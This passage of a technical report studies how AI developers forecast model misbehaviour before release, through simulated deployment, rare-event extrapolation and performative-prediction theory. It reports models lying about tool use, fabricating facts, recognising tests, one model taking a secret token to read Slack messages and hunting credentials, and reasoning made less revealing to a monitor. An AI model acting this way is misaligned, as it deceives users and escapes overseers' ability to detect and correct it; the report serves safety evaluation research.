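| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
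| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become about a sixth as common, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how reliable the method is in its current form.

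Across 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post about the same work, adds that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so anyone who knows which ones are common will get a high correlation. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming the same rates as GPT-5.2. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

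The team had registered a stricter comparison in advance, using the logarithmic score. The simulation scored better than GPT-5.2's old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A one-sided test gave p = 0.66, so it provided no evidence that the simulation was better overall. The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours, and the simulation would have had the better average if the fabricated facts category were excluded.

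Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed. By their measure of multiplicative error, it was closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Dividing the categories this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor in every category of the first group. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much.

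### A pipeline update after the release

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the team could not have tuned the new forecasts to fit them. But anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts. Those did not significantly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13).

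After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines, which made both baselines stronger. One was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The April forecasts still beat Challenging Prompts after the corrections (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as a confirmed result.

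Challenging Prompts is also a weak baseline for comparing forecasts of exact rates, because it was never meant to provide them. For each category, the team had to convert failures on hard prompts into real-world rates by fitting a two-parameter line to data from three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, this gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, when the real rate was 11.4.

### Environment fidelity and prefix shift

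A simulation can fail because its software and tools behave differently from the real ones, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues call the first problem environment fidelity error and the second prefix shift. To separate the two problems, they ran one more simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic (5.4 → 5.4).

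- The difference between that simulation and GPT-5.4's real rates measures environment fidelity, because the model and the source of the prefixes are the same.
- The difference between 5.4 → 5.4 and the original 5.4 → 5.2 measures prefix shift, because the model and the simulated environment are the same.

The two errors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. If the environment had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, and has since fixed this mismatch.

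Chance can't explain why the forecast for calculator hacking was so far below the real rate. About 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations were available as prefixes. If the team used all of them, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 is based on about three cases. At the real rate, it would have found about 70.

The small effect of prefix shift is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The real data cover only days 7 to 21 after GPT-5.4's release, when users had had little time to adapt. Williams and colleagues also say that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Rates also drift while the same model is in use, and the typical variation within that period was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt complicate that comparison. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most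 recent conversations.

### Simulating the tools

The environment is much harder to reproduce for coding agents, because one run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own employees. The simulator could use four sources of information:

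- the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real version of a final turn from a pair in which the other was simulated. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about chance. A more discerning judge might still find differences. The original run also helps less when the new model takes a different path, which is when an accurate forecast matters most.

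When GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic, it misbehaved at close to its real rates. The same simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post compares that prediction with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour.

### Can the model tell that it is a test?

Williams and colleagues also measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that a conversation is a test, in three ways. They asked a fresh copy of the model whether each conversation came from real use or an evaluation. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also searched that reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

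| Measure | Real conversations | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The ordinary evaluations were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

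The agent in the earlier example passes 1,000 tests because it recognises most of them. Prefixes from real conversations remove many of the clues such an agent could use, but two of the three measures rely on the model writing that it suspects a test.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three newer models each wrote a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these responses were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. When used to pick which of two models would have the lower rate of misbehaviour, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

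Outside auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. An outsider can therefore get a rough idea of which faults are common, but would struggle to detect a doubling in how often one occurs. The team also tested only OpenAI's models in this way, and WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's older models.

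### A forecast for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 Codex tasks from its own employees and had both models write a new final turn for each. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as serious (severity 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4), a reduction of 53%. Because these counts are small, the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 30% to 69%. In one serious case, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

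This forecast compares the behaviour of two models inside OpenAI, and OpenAI cautions against reading it as a direct measure of safety among outside customers. The card's description of the simulation includes no rates from Astra's real use for comparison.

Astra also seems to have detected the simulation more often than Sol. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found much higher rates of 41% to 51% in its own tests of Astra. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had expressed evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

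But excluding those tasks removes only the cases where a model writes down its suspicions. The same card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The monitor judged misbehaviour from that reasoning, so some of the fall in flags could be due to less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. Rates from real usage would have the same weakness if the same monitor measured them.

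### Faults too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one example.

New kinds of fault have to be more common for the audit to detect them. The audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but Williams and colleagues could test it on only that one new fault, which was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. If the audit never misses a fault that appears at least ten times, this result makes it unlikely that GPT-5.4 has a new fault in more than about one in 35,000 conversations.

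Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast events that never occur in the test sample (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). A query that gets a safe response in testing might still produce a harmful one once in a thousand attempts. They call the chance that a query produces a harmful response its elicitation probability, p. This resembles rerun consistency, except that it measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs rather than how often the same answer repeats.

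In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p. The method estimates how this maximum grows with the number of queries. It gives each query in the sample a score,

ψ = −ln( −ln p ),

which rises with p. Let ψ(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes a straight line,

ln( 1/n ) = a ψ(n) + b, with a < 0,

and fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. Solving for the score gives

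ψ(n) = −( ln n + b ) / a,

though the paper prints b with the opposite sign. Converting back with p = exp( −exp( −ψ ) ) gives the forecast.

The logarithm of the highest p therefore shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds, so the method continues as follows.

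| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see no misbehaviour. Among 100,000 queries, there should be one that triggers misbehaviour about once in 60 attempts.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard patterns, and the method assumes the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues justify this choice only by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

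### Testing the extrapolation

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses the whole sample instead of the ten highest scores. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

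| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

If each query gets one response, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces a harmful output. This can be high even when every p is low. For instance, 100,000 queries with a p of one in 100,000 each give a 63% chance.

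The method clearly beats the log-normal, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. It is better to forecast too high, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

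Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a model can compute in a single pass, but someone seeking harmful instructions would accept many wordings. So Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 full responses to each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and looked for a key term anywhere in the response. In this smaller test, they correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the most successful query would work more than half the time. Sampling takes a lot of compute, and 500 responses are too few to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

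They also tested choices such as whether to resist being shut down, using 100,000 different system prompts and questions with two possible answers. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no prompt in the sample made the bad choice more likely than not. A model may act differently in open-ended work than it does on such questions.

All of these forecasts cover at most about a thousand times as many queries as the sample, while a popular model may receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue but have not tested it that far. They also drew the sample and the larger set from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when they fail. If one query in ten million contains an unusual trigger that the sample lacks, researchers cannot detect it from the sample's ten highest scores.

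Williams and colleagues suggest another way to measure rare faults, by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, but always within an identifiable 1% of them. Within that 1%, the rate is one in 100,000, so a million simulated conversations of that kind would contain about ten cases. Dividing the measured rate by 100 would give the overall rate. The method depends on knowing which 1% to sample, and it would miss faults that occur elsewhere.

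## Forecasts that change the behaviour they forecast

Suppose a developer replays old conversations with a new model, forecasts that the model will often lie about its tools, and retrains it for that reason. The released model then lies less often. The forecast looks wrong, although it was right about the model the developer tested.

A performative forecast is one whose release or use changes the probability of what it forecasts. The reaction function R describes this effect. If someone issues the forecast q, then R(q) is the probability of the outcome that follows. As an invented example, suppose a harness writes a forecast of failure into a coding agent's prompt before each run. With a forecast of 0%, or none at all, the agent skips its checks and fails 60% of the time. Each ten points added to the forecast make it more careful and lower its failure rate by five points, so

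R(q) = 0.6 − 0.5q.

When the forecast is a 60% chance of failure, the agent fails in only 30% of runs. When the forecast is 40%, the agent fails in 40% of runs, so the forecast is accurate even though it changed the agent's behaviour. A forecast q is self-consistent if q = R(q), where R(q) is the failure rate that results when the forecast is q.

Most research on performative forecasts concerns people and markets, but a machine can also react to a forecast. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) discusses A. Grünbaum's example of a fire-control system that aims a gun and "obeys only natural laws". If the system predicts a miss, it corrects its aim, which makes the prediction false.

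### Influence, drift and plain error

A forecast can be wrong even if the agent did not react to it. Suppose the forecaster gives every run of the coding agent a 60% chance of failure, but only 30% of the runs fail. The agent may have reacted to the forecast, the tasks may have become easier, or the forecast may have been wrong from the start. An operator can separate these explanations by hiding the forecast from the agent in a random half of the runs. The table shows the failure rate expected under each explanation.

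| Explanation | Last month, forecast hidden | This month, forecast hidden | This month, forecast shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reacts to the forecast | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| The tasks have become easier | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| The forecast was always wrong | 30% | 30% | 30% |

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses the term "deployment effect" for the difference that deploying a system makes to outcomes. If operators can't hide the forecasts, they have to look for signs of the forecasts' influence in the incoming data stream. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses this problem.

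*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes external drift, such as an ageing population of hospital patients, from drift that a predictive model causes. The model can change which cases arrive or how a given case turns out. Users of a coding agent might stop submitting tasks forecast as likely to fail, or the agent might handle the same tasks differently.

A forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether it influenced the outcome, as two medical examples illustrate. When a hospital predicts that a patient will soon return, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the return, so the forecast looks wrong. When a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death makes the forecast appear accurate in the hospital's records, even if the patient would otherwise have lived. Similarly, if a coding agent gives up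 after reading a high forecast of failure, the forecast will appear accurate even if the agent could have succeeded.

### Morgenstern's argument and the fixed-point reply

Economists debated whether accurate public forecasts are possible long before machine learning. Morgenstern (1928), in *Wirtschaftsprognose*, a book on economic forecasting, held that they are not. Based on the account in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, one can set out his argument in four steps:

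1. People read and believe a forecast published with enough authority.
2. They change their plans because of it.
3. Their new plans change the outcome.
4. The outcome therefore differs from the forecast.

A forecaster could try to allow for the reaction, but readers would then react to the adjusted forecast. Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to travel to Dover, Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can anticipate that too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover, and so on without end.

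In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued that a public forecast can be correct even though it changes the outcome. Herbert Simon argued the same about election forecasts in the same year. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the outcome that follows its publication, so a forecaster adjusting for the public's reaction can stop there. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that such a forecast exists whenever the outcome is bounded and the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

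If the forecast is a single probability q and R is continuous, at least one forecast is self-consistent. The gap R(q) − q can't be negative at a forecast of 0%, because no probability is below zero, and it can't be positive at 100%, because no probability is above one. Since R is continuous, the gap must be zero somewhere from 0% to 100%, and a forecast is self-consistent wherever the gap is zero. For the coding agent, the gap is 0.6 − 1.5q, which is zero at 40%.

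If the probability of an event doesn't vary continuously with its forecast, there may be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose an agent always fails without a safeguard and never fails with it, and an operator turns the safeguard on whenever the forecast probability of failure exceeds 50%. The agent then fails after any forecast of 50% or less and succeeds after any higher one, so no forecast matches the actual probability of failure. Operators often use thresholds in this way, so Morgenstern's conclusion can hold for an ordinary monitor.

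Continuity is also a strange assumption for an agent that reads text. A harness that prints whole percentages can issue only 101 forecasts, and a language model may respond differently to "50%" and "51%". If raising the forecast by one point never changes the failure rate by more than two points, some printed forecast must be within 1.5 points of the rate it produces, but this isn't guaranteed if the rate can jump further.

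Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to calculate it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people believe the forecast. In their model, suppliers of a commodity base their price expectations partly on the published prediction, so the correct prediction depends on how much they believe it. If our coding agent reacted only half as strongly, R would be 0.6 − 0.25q and the self-consistent forecast would be 48% instead of 40%. A new version of the language model might well react more or less strongly to the forecast in its prompt.

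Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further limit in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Which way people react to a forecast is also hard to establish. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, researchers still dispute whether early leaders in elections tend to gain or lose support. In a survey experiment with American citizens, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls. This research is about voters, so it doesn't show whether a language model that reads "you will probably fail" tries harder or gives up.

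### Does updating reach the self-consistent forecast?

A forecaster who doesn't know the reaction function can still update the forecast after seeing what happens. Suppose the forecaster starts from a log of the coding agent's runs without forecasts, in which 60% failed. The first forecast is therefore 60%, and 30% of the next runs fail. The forecaster changes the forecast to 30%, and 45% fail. Continuing this way gives

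0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375, 0.4125, …

which settles at 0.4. The distance from 0.4 halves at every step, because the slope of the reaction is −0.5, and the forecasts alternate between too high and too low.

An agent that reacts more strongly can prevent the forecasts from settling. Let R(q) = 1 − 1.5q, with the failure rate staying at zero once the formula would make it negative. The self-consistent forecast is again 40%. But if the forecaster starts at 42%, the forecasts run approximately

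0.42, 0.37, 0.45, 0.33, 0.50, 0.25, 0.63, 0.06, 0.91, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

and alternate between 0% and 100% from then on. Each error is 1.5 times as large as the one before until the forecasts reach the limits. In this example, smaller corrections solve the problem. If the forecaster averages the old forecast with the newly observed rate, the forecasts run 0.42, 0.395, 0.401 and quickly approach 0.4.

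When an agent tends to do whatever the forecast predicts, there can be several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose the agent fails 10% of the time after any forecast up to 30%, and 90% of the time after any forecast of 70% or more, because it gives up. Between those forecasts, the failure rate rises in a straight line. Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% are then all self-consistent. If a forecaster starts at 51% and sets each new forecast to the failure rate that followed the last one, the next forecasts will be 52%, 54%, 58%, 66%, 82% and finally 90%. A forecaster who starts at 49% and does the same will end at 10%. Both end up perfectly calibrated for the same agent, although it fails 90% of the time under the first forecaster and 10% of the time under the second.

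In Palacio-Vera's model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, as when drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do the same as others, as in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe the public forecast. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the public forecast, it can come true even though the forecaster's private expectation was wrong. These results come from a mathematical model of people, but many AI agents sharing a server might also behave like hermits if they all read the same forecast of congestion.

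### Stable and optimal models

A trained forecaster issues different forecasts for different cases, so its reaction function has to describe the effect of a whole model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, write θ for the forecaster's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people act on its forecasts. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

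PR(θ) = average of loss( z; θ ), with each case z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice, because they affect both the forecasts and the data on which one scores them.

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that the stable model brings about, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself bring about.

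Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. We can adapt their numbers to a coding agent that reads forecasts of its own success. Suppose the agent succeeds on 70% of tasks in a familiar programming language when the forecast is 50%, and each increase of ten percentage points in the forecast raises its success rate by two points. The same relationship holds for tasks in an unfamiliar language, with 30% in place of 70%. The table gives the results for familiar tasks, using the squared difference between forecast and outcome as the loss.

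| Forecaster | Forecast | Success rate that follows | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on runs with a 50% forecast | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal forecaster exaggerates the chance of success by six points. The higher forecast makes success a little more likely, and more certain outcomes are easier to predict. This gain outweighs the penalty for the exaggeration.

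A forecaster could not learn this from the existing log. On runs that followed the stable forecast of 75%, a forecast of 83% has an average squared error of 0.194, which is worse than the stable forecast's 0.188. Its error falls to 0.183 only when the agent reads the higher forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting existing data "learning" and moving the data to a more favourable distribution "steering". They compare stable models to echo chambers, because no other model has a lower error on the data that a stable model brings about. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) add in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that one can check stability using data from a single deployed model, but checking optimality requires knowing what data every alternative model would bring about.

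Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Their condition uses three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the parameters change. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when either the parameters or the data change.
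- Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum rate at which the loss curves upwards. A high value means that the loss rises quickly on either side of the best parameters.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error and a single forecast, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The first coding agent has ε = 0.5, which matches the halving we saw, and the agent for which retraining did not converge has ε = 1.5.

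Each assumption is necessary for a general guarantee. If the loss is linear, for example, the best parameter is always at one end of the allowed range. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case of this kind where retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the reaction, even though 0 is stable. They also examine a threshold like the one above, where retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 and no stable model exists. The optimal forecast in that case is 50%, although it never matches the outcome.

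Under similar assumptions, every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound can be loose. For the first coding agent, it allows a gap of 50 percentage points, but the stable forecast is 40% and the optimal one is 42.5%, a gap of only 2.5 points.

The convergence theorem is harder to apply to a real monitor. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not cover most neural forecasters. With finite data, the guarantee requires ε to be below half of γ/β, and the number of samples needed in each round grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper's experiments simulate a bank whose loan applicants alter their financial details to look safer. The starting data come from real borrowers, but the researchers assumed how applicants would react.

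### Calibrated forecasts for any reaction

The 1954 argument and the 2020 convergence theorem both require the reaction to vary continuously with the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts without this assumption. The reaction can be any function of the case and the issued forecast, including one with jumps. Outcomes must lie within a fixed range, and the forecasts may change the outcomes but not which cases arrive. The result also depends on a particular definition of calibration and on randomised forecasts.

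Calibration here means passing a chosen set of tests. Each test is a function c that gives a weight between −1 and 1 to a case x and its forecast p. The forecaster passes if

| average of c(x, p) × ( y − p ) | ≤ tolerance,

where y is the outcome that follows the forecast. A test with weight 1 everywhere checks only that the average forecast equals the average outcome. A test with weight 1 for Python tasks and 0 for others checks the same thing within Python tasks. The concrete algorithm that Perdomo uses needs tests that are continuous in p, so they can't treat a forecast of 50% completely differently from one of 50.01%.

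The forecaster first goes through a series of real cases, publishing a forecast for each one and observing the outcome. Perdomo's example algorithm, K29, records its error each time. For every forecast it could issue next, it adds up these past errors, giving the most weight to similar cases with similar forecasts. A positive total means that such forecasts have been too low. The algorithm looks for a forecast at which the total is zero, and if there is none, it issues 0% or 100%. Because the tests are continuous, the total has no jumps, so Simon's crossing argument works here too. It is applied to the algorithm's record of errors instead of the world's reaction, so that reaction can be arbitrarily irregular.

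After n cases, the forecaster has n versions, one from each step. For each new case, it picks one at random, with equal probability, and issues that version's forecast. The error on each test shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. With ten tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 cases and 0.012 after a million.

In the threshold case, where the event happens exactly when its forecast is 50% or less, a forecaster can randomise as follows.

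| Share of cases | Forecast | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | Always |
| Half | 51% | Never |
| All cases | 50.5% on average | 50% |

The two averages differ by half a point, and the forecaster can make this gap arbitrarily small by moving the two forecasts closer together. A continuous test gives almost the same weight to both forecasts, so their large errors nearly cancel.

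This is weaker than the calibration defined at the beginning of the report, because the mixture is calibrated only for an observer who can't, or doesn't, separate the 50% forecasts from the 51% forecasts. The event happened every time after a forecast of 50% and never after a forecast of 51%. For an agent or operator who reads one particular forecast, "about 50%" is therefore as wrong as it would be for any other event whose outcome is certain.

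The choice of tests matters as well. If the only test compares the average forecast with the event's overall frequency, K29 alternates between forecasts of 100% and 0% in the threshold case. The event never happens after a forecast of 100% and always happens after a forecast of 0%, so every forecast is as wrong as possible, yet the average forecast and the frequency are both 50%. The same alternation counts as failure when it results from retraining. A test that weights each error by the forecast would detect the problem.

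Perdomo warns that even forecasts that pass a rich set of tests may be undesirable. In his example, the event happens slightly more often than forecast after any forecast up to 50%, and slightly less often after any higher one:

R(q) = q + 0.01 if q ≤ 0.5, and q − 0.01 if q > 0.5.

This reaction also has no self-consistent forecast. Mixing 50% with a number just above it passes every continuous test in the limit, but the average squared error is about 0.25, practically the worst of any forecast in this example. The forecasts also don't help tell one case from another. Always forecasting 0% would give an error of 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time. Always forecasting 100% would do equally well, because the event would then happen 99% of the time.

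The calibrated forecaster does badly because the tests measure only whether forecasts match the outcomes that follow, not whether they bring about more predictable outcomes. Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a forecaster that passes suitable tests is performatively stable, but it need not be close to optimal.

But low error is a questionable goal too. If the event is a failure by a coding agent, always issuing 0% makes failure rare, and always issuing 100% makes it nearly certain, with exactly the same accuracy. In the threshold case, a constant forecast of 51% would prevent every failure while being wrong every time. An operator would presumably prefer that to a calibrated mixture under which half the runs fail. ("What a forecaster gains by influencing the outcome" covers how scoring rules can reward such influence.)

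### Measuring an agent's reaction

None of these works on performative forecasts measures the reaction function of an AI agent. Their cases are loan applicants, patients, pupils, drivers, voters and markets. The closest evidence in this report comes from ProbGuard, whose warnings led a household agent to behave unsafely less often. But comparing runs with and without warnings does not show how the agent's behaviour would change as a stated probability rose from 10% to 90%.

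Researchers could measure how an agent reacts to a forecast by rerunning it from the same prefix with different forecasts in its prompt. With 400 runs per forecast, they would measure each failure rate to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If they left the forecast out of the prompt, they would get a failure rate of 60% for the first coding agent, whichever forecast it later reads.

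Reruns also offer a better way to find a self-consistent forecast than repeated updating. The forecaster tries 50% first. If fewer than half of the runs fail, a continuous reaction must have a self-consistent forecast below 50%, so the forecaster tries 25% next and keeps halving the range. For the first coding agent, the trials would be 50%, 25%, 37.5% and 43.75%, closing in on 40%. The method works just as well for the agent that reacts too strongly for repeated updating to settle. In the threshold case, every run would fail at the first forecast of 50%, and none would fail at later forecasts such as 75%, 62.5% and 56.25%. The range would close in on 50%, but the failure rates at its two ends would stay at 100% and 0%, which would suggest a jump there rather than a self-consistent forecast.

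These measurements are useful only if the reaction stays the same. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic theory assumes an environment without memory, which reacts to each model as if it were the first. People who have seen many false alarms are unlikely to behave that way. The assumption fits a frozen agent that starts every run with an empty context well, but not an agent that keeps notes between runs, which may record that earlier forecasts were wrong and begin to ignore them. Training the agent on traces that contain forecasts can also change its reaction (covered in "Training a system on predictions of its own behaviour"), so researchers would have to measure the reaction again after each update.

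## What a forecaster gains by influencing the outcome

The optimal forecaster in the previous section overstated an agent's chance of success by six points because the higher forecast made the outcome easier to predict. Whether a forecaster gains from influencing the outcome this way depends on the scoring rule.

Squared error, like the logarithmic score, is a proper scoring rule. It is also strictly proper, because every report other than the true probability has a worse expected score. If an event has probability p and the forecaster reports q, the expected loss is

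p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right measures the report's inaccuracy. The second measures the event's unpredictability, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. If the report can't affect p, the forecaster controls only the first term, and reporting p reduces it to zero. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most work on scoring rules relies on the assumption that the report can't affect p, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

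Now suppose a coding agent reads the forecast of its own success. Its success rate starts at 60% and moves halfway towards whatever the forecast says, so

R(q) = 0.5q + 0.5 × 0.6.

The report now affects both terms.

| Forecast | Success rate that follows | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

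The self-consistent forecast of 60% is perfectly accurate, but a forecast of 100% has a lower loss. Although it is 20 points too high, it raises the agent's success rate to 80%. An operator might welcome the extra successes. But if the event were a failure, a forecast of 100% would still have the lower loss, and the agent would fail 80% of the time instead of 60%.

The logarithmic score rules out a forecast of 100% but still rewards exaggeration. The forecaster scores best by reporting about 82%, after which the agent succeeds 71% of the time.

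### Which scoring rules resist influence

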